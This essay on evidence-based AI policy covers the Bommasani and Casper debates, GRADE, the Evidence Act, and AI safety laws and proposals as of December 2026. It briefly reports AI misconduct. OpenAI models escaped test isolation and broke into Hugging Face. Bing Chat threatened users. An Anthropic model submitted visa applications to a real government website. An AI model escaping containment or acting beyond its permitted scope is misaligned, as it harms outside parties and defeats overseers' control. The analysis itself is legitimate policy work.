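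Suppose a safety rule would cost $100 million a year and would prevent $300 million of harm a year if a suspected risk is real. Officials think there is a 25% chance that it is. On average the rule would lose $25 million a year (0.25 × 300 − 100), so they wait. If nobody investigates, their estimate stays the same and they keep waiting, even if the risk is real. But if companies could settle the question within a year by keeping records that cost $5 million, officials could then pass the rule only if the risk proved real, for an average gain of $50 million in each later year (0.25 × 200).

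If the harm were $1 billion a year, passing the rule at once and using the records to decide whether to keep it would be better (0.25 × $1,000 million − $100 million = $150 million). This assumes that officials would repeal a rule that proved useless, which governments often fail to do.

### The case for waiting

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) mostly oppose waiting for more evidence before governments act, but their paper, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quotes several people who favor it. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in 2024 that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand AI's marginal risk, the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. In *AI Snake Oil*, the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write that nobody can calibrate estimates of the risk from human-level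 AI, because there are no past data. They think policymakers shouldn't act on speculative estimates.

The view that regulation should wait for evidence prevailed in California in 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on advanced AI models that the legislature had passed. Newsom said that policy must rest on empirical evidence and science. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had written that there was little scientific evidence of such models causing mass casualties, and that the bill could have unintended consequences for American competitiveness.

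A mistaken rule can be costly even if the danger it addresses is real. Employers in New York City pay for yearly bias audits that can't show whether hiring software picks people who can do the job. And while legislators wait, AI companies must still follow existing laws on fraud, discrimination and negligence.

But the argument that the risks are hypothetical is weaker now, at least for hacking. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them during an internal cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for safeguards now, which governments would strengthen as they learn from experience. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, the narrower law that California passed in 2025, but *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that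 in August 2026 the company asked the state to toughen it. OpenAI's support doesn't show that the rules are cheap to follow, because a company of its size can absorb the cost more easily than a small rival.

### Policies that produce evidence

Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 19 co-authors, including Narayanan, took a middle position in *Science* in July 2025. They want evidence to guide AI policy and policy to speed up the gathering of evidence. They acknowledge that a demand for evidence can be an excuse for doing nothing, since tobacco and fossil fuel companies used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation.

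They want evidence to be credible and actionable, and recommend focusing on marginal risk. The trial with novices in a biology laboratory measured this kind of risk, because the comparison group could use the internet. The idea is harder to apply to an AI agent that escapes from a test, because search engines provide no baseline for that behavior.

Most of the group's recommendations are ways to obtain evidence. The group wants governments to encourage developers to evaluate models before release, with help from trusted outsiders. Readers can interpret the results only if they know how much time and access the outsiders had, whether the developer paid them, and whether they could publish unfavourable findings. The group also wants governments to require large developers to disclose more about their safety practices to the public as well as officials, because journalists and academics are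 often the first to identify harm. After release, governments should monitor harm, but nobody has yet set precise standards for what counts as an adverse event, who must report it and who needs to know.

Outside researchers also need protection. To measure how easily someone could misuse a model, they often have to break its safeguards, which violates the usual terms of service and can lead to a ban or a lawsuit. Bommasani's group proposes a safe harbour, which would shield researchers from legal liability if they follow set rules and disclose problems responsibly. Contracts can block even ordinary testing. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a leading law school that nearly signed a licence forbidding any "test or review" of an AI platform. The two sides removed the restriction after last-minute negotiations.

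Finally, the group wants governments to agree in advance on if-then rules that link findings to responses, as they do in fiscal and disaster policy. People who disagree about whether a danger will arise can still agree on what to do if it does.

Whoever drafts such rules has to decide who bears the burden of proof when a result is inconclusive. For example, a rule might require a developer to add safeguards if its model raises beginners' success in the laboratory by more than half. The trial with novices found no such effect, but it was too small to rule one out. Its result would trigger the safeguards if developers had to prove safety, but not if regulators had to prove harm.

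### GRADE and the Evidence Act

Bommasani's group points to medicine for a way of deciding how far to trust a finding. Under GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), reviewers rate the evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high, and observational studies usually start at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for any of five problems:

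- weaknesses in how researchers ran the studies
- results that conflict
- evidence about different people or treatments from the ones in question
- wide confidence intervals
- signs that researchers left some results unpublished

They can also raise the rating, for instance if the effect is very large.

By these criteria, the laboratory trial would start with a high rating, but might drop to low as evidence about current models because its confidence interval was wide and the models it used are out of date. The before-and-after study of sepsis alerts would start with a low rating, which its weaknesses could reduce further.

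GRADE rates the certainty of the evidence separately from the strength of the recommendation. A panel may strongly recommend a treatment on weak evidence if patients are likely to die without it. A similar system for AI would help legislators judge how certain a finding is, but they would still have to decide how much certainty to require before acting.

The group's other model is the Evidence Act, which President Trump signed in 2019. It requires each US federal agency to draw up a learning agenda (a prioritised list of questions about its programmes) and an evaluation plan (the studies that will answer them), and to appoint an evaluation officer. Bommasani's group wants the administration to use the Act for AI.

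Daniel Ho, a member of Bommasani's group, and two colleagues have since examined the Act's record and found that agencies' evaluation plans contain almost nothing about AI. In 2024, the Department of Homeland Security reported 26 AI applications that could affect people's rights, including facial recognition and traveller screening, but its 2025 plan covers none of them. Seven other agencies also left AI evaluation out of their plans.

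Money is part of the reason. Congress rejected a proposal to let agencies spend a small share of their programme budgets on evaluation, and told them to use existing procedures. The Treasury has more than 100,000 staff, but fewer than five work full-time on evaluation. Agencies can also decide for themselves which programmes are significant enough to study. The Department of Labor listed 26 projects in its plan for 2023–24 and two in its plan for 2026.

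In a Colorado trial, researchers tested generative AI that helped staff gather facts about unemployment claims. The staff liked it, and the results looked better than past performance, but the tool saved no time compared with a control group. An agency that had relied on staff opinions or a before-and-after comparison might have bought the tool for a benefit it didn't provide.

### How a high bar can block the evidence

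Bommasani's group wrote in a 2024 article that risks should meet a high evidentiary standard before policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy. Casper and colleagues responded in February 2025, before the *Science* article appeared. They think such a standard leads governments to neglect whatever the existing record leaves out.

One reason evidence is missing is that companies disclose it selectively. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on the cause, though one could have helped other developers. Companies may also avoid creating evidence. Lawyers warn engineers against writing down faults because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court.

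Some harms are harder to measure than others. Developers can train a model not to insult a demographic group, and can easily check whether the training worked. Subtler bias, such as the traits the model associates with different groups, can remain and is harder to detect. Harms that have never happened leave no record. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before the tenth killed its crew in 1986. Nine successes are consistent with a failure rate as high as 28% per flight (0.72⁹ ≈ 0.05).

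Finally, the companies that governments might regulate fund much of the research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2023. This shows that industry has the means to influence the research record, but not that its results are wrong. To test for bias, researchers would have to compare company-funded studies with independent ones on the same questions. Casper and colleagues also point out that the 2024 article didn't disclose the industry ties of five of its 17 authors. The *Science* article does list such ties.

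### Rules on process and rules on substance

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that a lack of evidence can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules produce the evidence.

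They propose 15 objectives, all of them about process:

| Type | Objectives |
|---|---|
| Institutions | Government institutes that study risks and evaluate systems |
| Documentation by developers | Registration of frontier models; basic facts and intended uses; internal risk assessments; independent risk assessments; plans to reduce risks; monitoring reports after release; security measures; computing power used; shutdown procedures |
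| Accountability | Access to these documents (redacted for the public, complete for regulators); power for courts to compare a developer's documents with its competitors' |
| Other measures | Labels on AI-generated content; protection for whistleblowers; incident reporting |

By their count, the EU had fully met nine of these objectives and partly met five by February 2025, while the United States had fully met one.

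Some object that this is too much paperwork. Casper and colleagues reply that leading developers have already promised to do the most burdensome parts. Others fear that the documents will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues answer that if this happens, it will be because the evidence persuaded people, and that a democracy shouldn't protect itself from information. These replies are reasonable, but they don't estimate what the 15 objectives would cost. Process rules can also fail to produce much evidence. Few employers have published anything under New York City's audit law, which is a process rule.

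### Where the two groups differ

The two groups agree on more than the title of the 2025 critique suggests. Both think governments should act now to obtain evidence, and both recommend pre-release evaluation, disclosure, monitoring and incident reporting. Neither thinks governments need proof of harm before asking companies for information.

Bommasani's group and Casper's group disagree more about substantive rules when evidence is thin. In 2024, Bommasani's group asked for a high standard of evidence, although the *Science* article doesn't repeat that demand. Casper and colleagues worry that any general standard will give industry an excuse for delay. They also doubt that research on marginal risk can settle the matter, because forecasts of future risk are always partly speculative.

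Researchers also disagree about which developers the rules should cover. Bommasani's group warns against thresholds based entirely on the cost or computing power of training a model, since these are poor measures of danger. Casper and colleagues accept the criticism for substantive rules but defend such thresholds for process rules, where the worst result is that some companies fill in forms unnecessarily. That seems right for a registration form but is less clear for an independent risk assessment, which could be expensive for a small developer.

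### What the law compels

The laws and proposals of late 2026 are mostly process rules, but they differ in what evidence they would produce and who would see it.

| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Evidence | Who would see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2026 | Developers' tests, risk assessments and incident reports; the Commission's own tests | Mainly the Commission |
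| California's SB 53 | In force | Safety frameworks and reports on new models | The public |
| | | Incident reports | State officials |
| New York and Illinois frontier laws | Passed | Similar to California's | Similar to California's |
| Three proposals in the US Congress | None passed | Government evaluations of models | A new federal regulator |
| UK committee report | Recommendations only | Tests before release, independent checks and incident reports | Depends on any law that follows |

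Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their market access and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month.

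The Commission can therefore check a developer's claims without the developer's consent. The public will see much less, because developers send most of the detailed evidence to the Commission in confidence. OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face break-in, but GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that EU rules don't require independent investigations of such incidents or require developers to share the lessons with one another. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers tests like the one from which OpenAI's models escaped.

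*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes California's SB 53 as an attempt to ease the evidence dilemma. The law lets developers design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices so that officials can check it. The report's lead writer, Scott Singer, also belongs to Bommasani's group, so its support for this approach isn't independent confirmation.

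Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model that summarises their risk assessments and the role outsiders played in them. Anyone can compare these documents across companies. Developers report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which will publish anonymised summaries from 2027.

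California officials said that the first well-known incident, the Hugging Face break-in, didn't meet the threshold for mandatory reporting under the state's first AI safety law. As passed, the law mainly covers incidents involving death, injury or catastrophe. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both California bills, thinks leaving out such an incident was a mistake.

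GovAI recommends that reporting laws cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. If one escape in 100 injures someone and the law requires reports only of injuries, investigators will receive one report for every 100 escapes and have little to learn from. GovAI also recommends independent investigations of the most serious cases and rules on which data developers must preserve. To calculate an incident rate, officials would need to know how many hours the agents had run, just as they need mileage to calculate a crash rate for driverless cars.

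Staff may know about incidents that a company doesn't report. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed which employees qualify.

According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the New York and Illinois laws, like California's, combine transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. They target the largest developers. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that this focus is too narrow, because University of Toronto researchers have shown that freely available models running on local machines can power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. A frontier developer might never learn of such an attack, so someone else would have to report it.

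The US federal government has relied mostly on requests so far. After Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a real State Department website, the White House said developers must disclose incidents immediately. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that officials began to design a process for disclosure and that three agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents.

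By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. This gives developers a strong reason to produce evidence, since they can't sell the model without approval. But a check at release could miss harm that a model does inside the company beforehand.

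The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would address that problem by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. METR and the other outside assessors work there only by agreement, but a company couldn't simply withdraw from an arrangement required by law. Most of the draft's measures would start after 18 months. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so its evaluations would matter more than any fixed limit. In all three cases, the regulator would see the evidence first, and other researchers could check its conclusions only if it published the results and methods.

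The United Kingdom has no law on frontier AI safety. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, warns that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that the AI Security Institute will see new models before release, or that companies will disclose incidents. Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, had told the committee in September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

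The committee identifies ten gaps in British policy. Five concern evidence: legal access to models, independent verification of companies' claims, proof of safety before release, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. If Parliament filled these gaps, the institute could test a model without its developer's agreement, and officials would learn of incidents that they now hear about only if someone chooses to disclose them. The public would still depend on what the institute and the developers published.

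The other five concern what the government could do about a dangerous model, including the power to halt its use. The first on the committee's list is that Britain hasn't defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable. Until it does, even if the institute measured a risk precisely, ministers would still have to decide whether it was too high while the developer waited to release the model.
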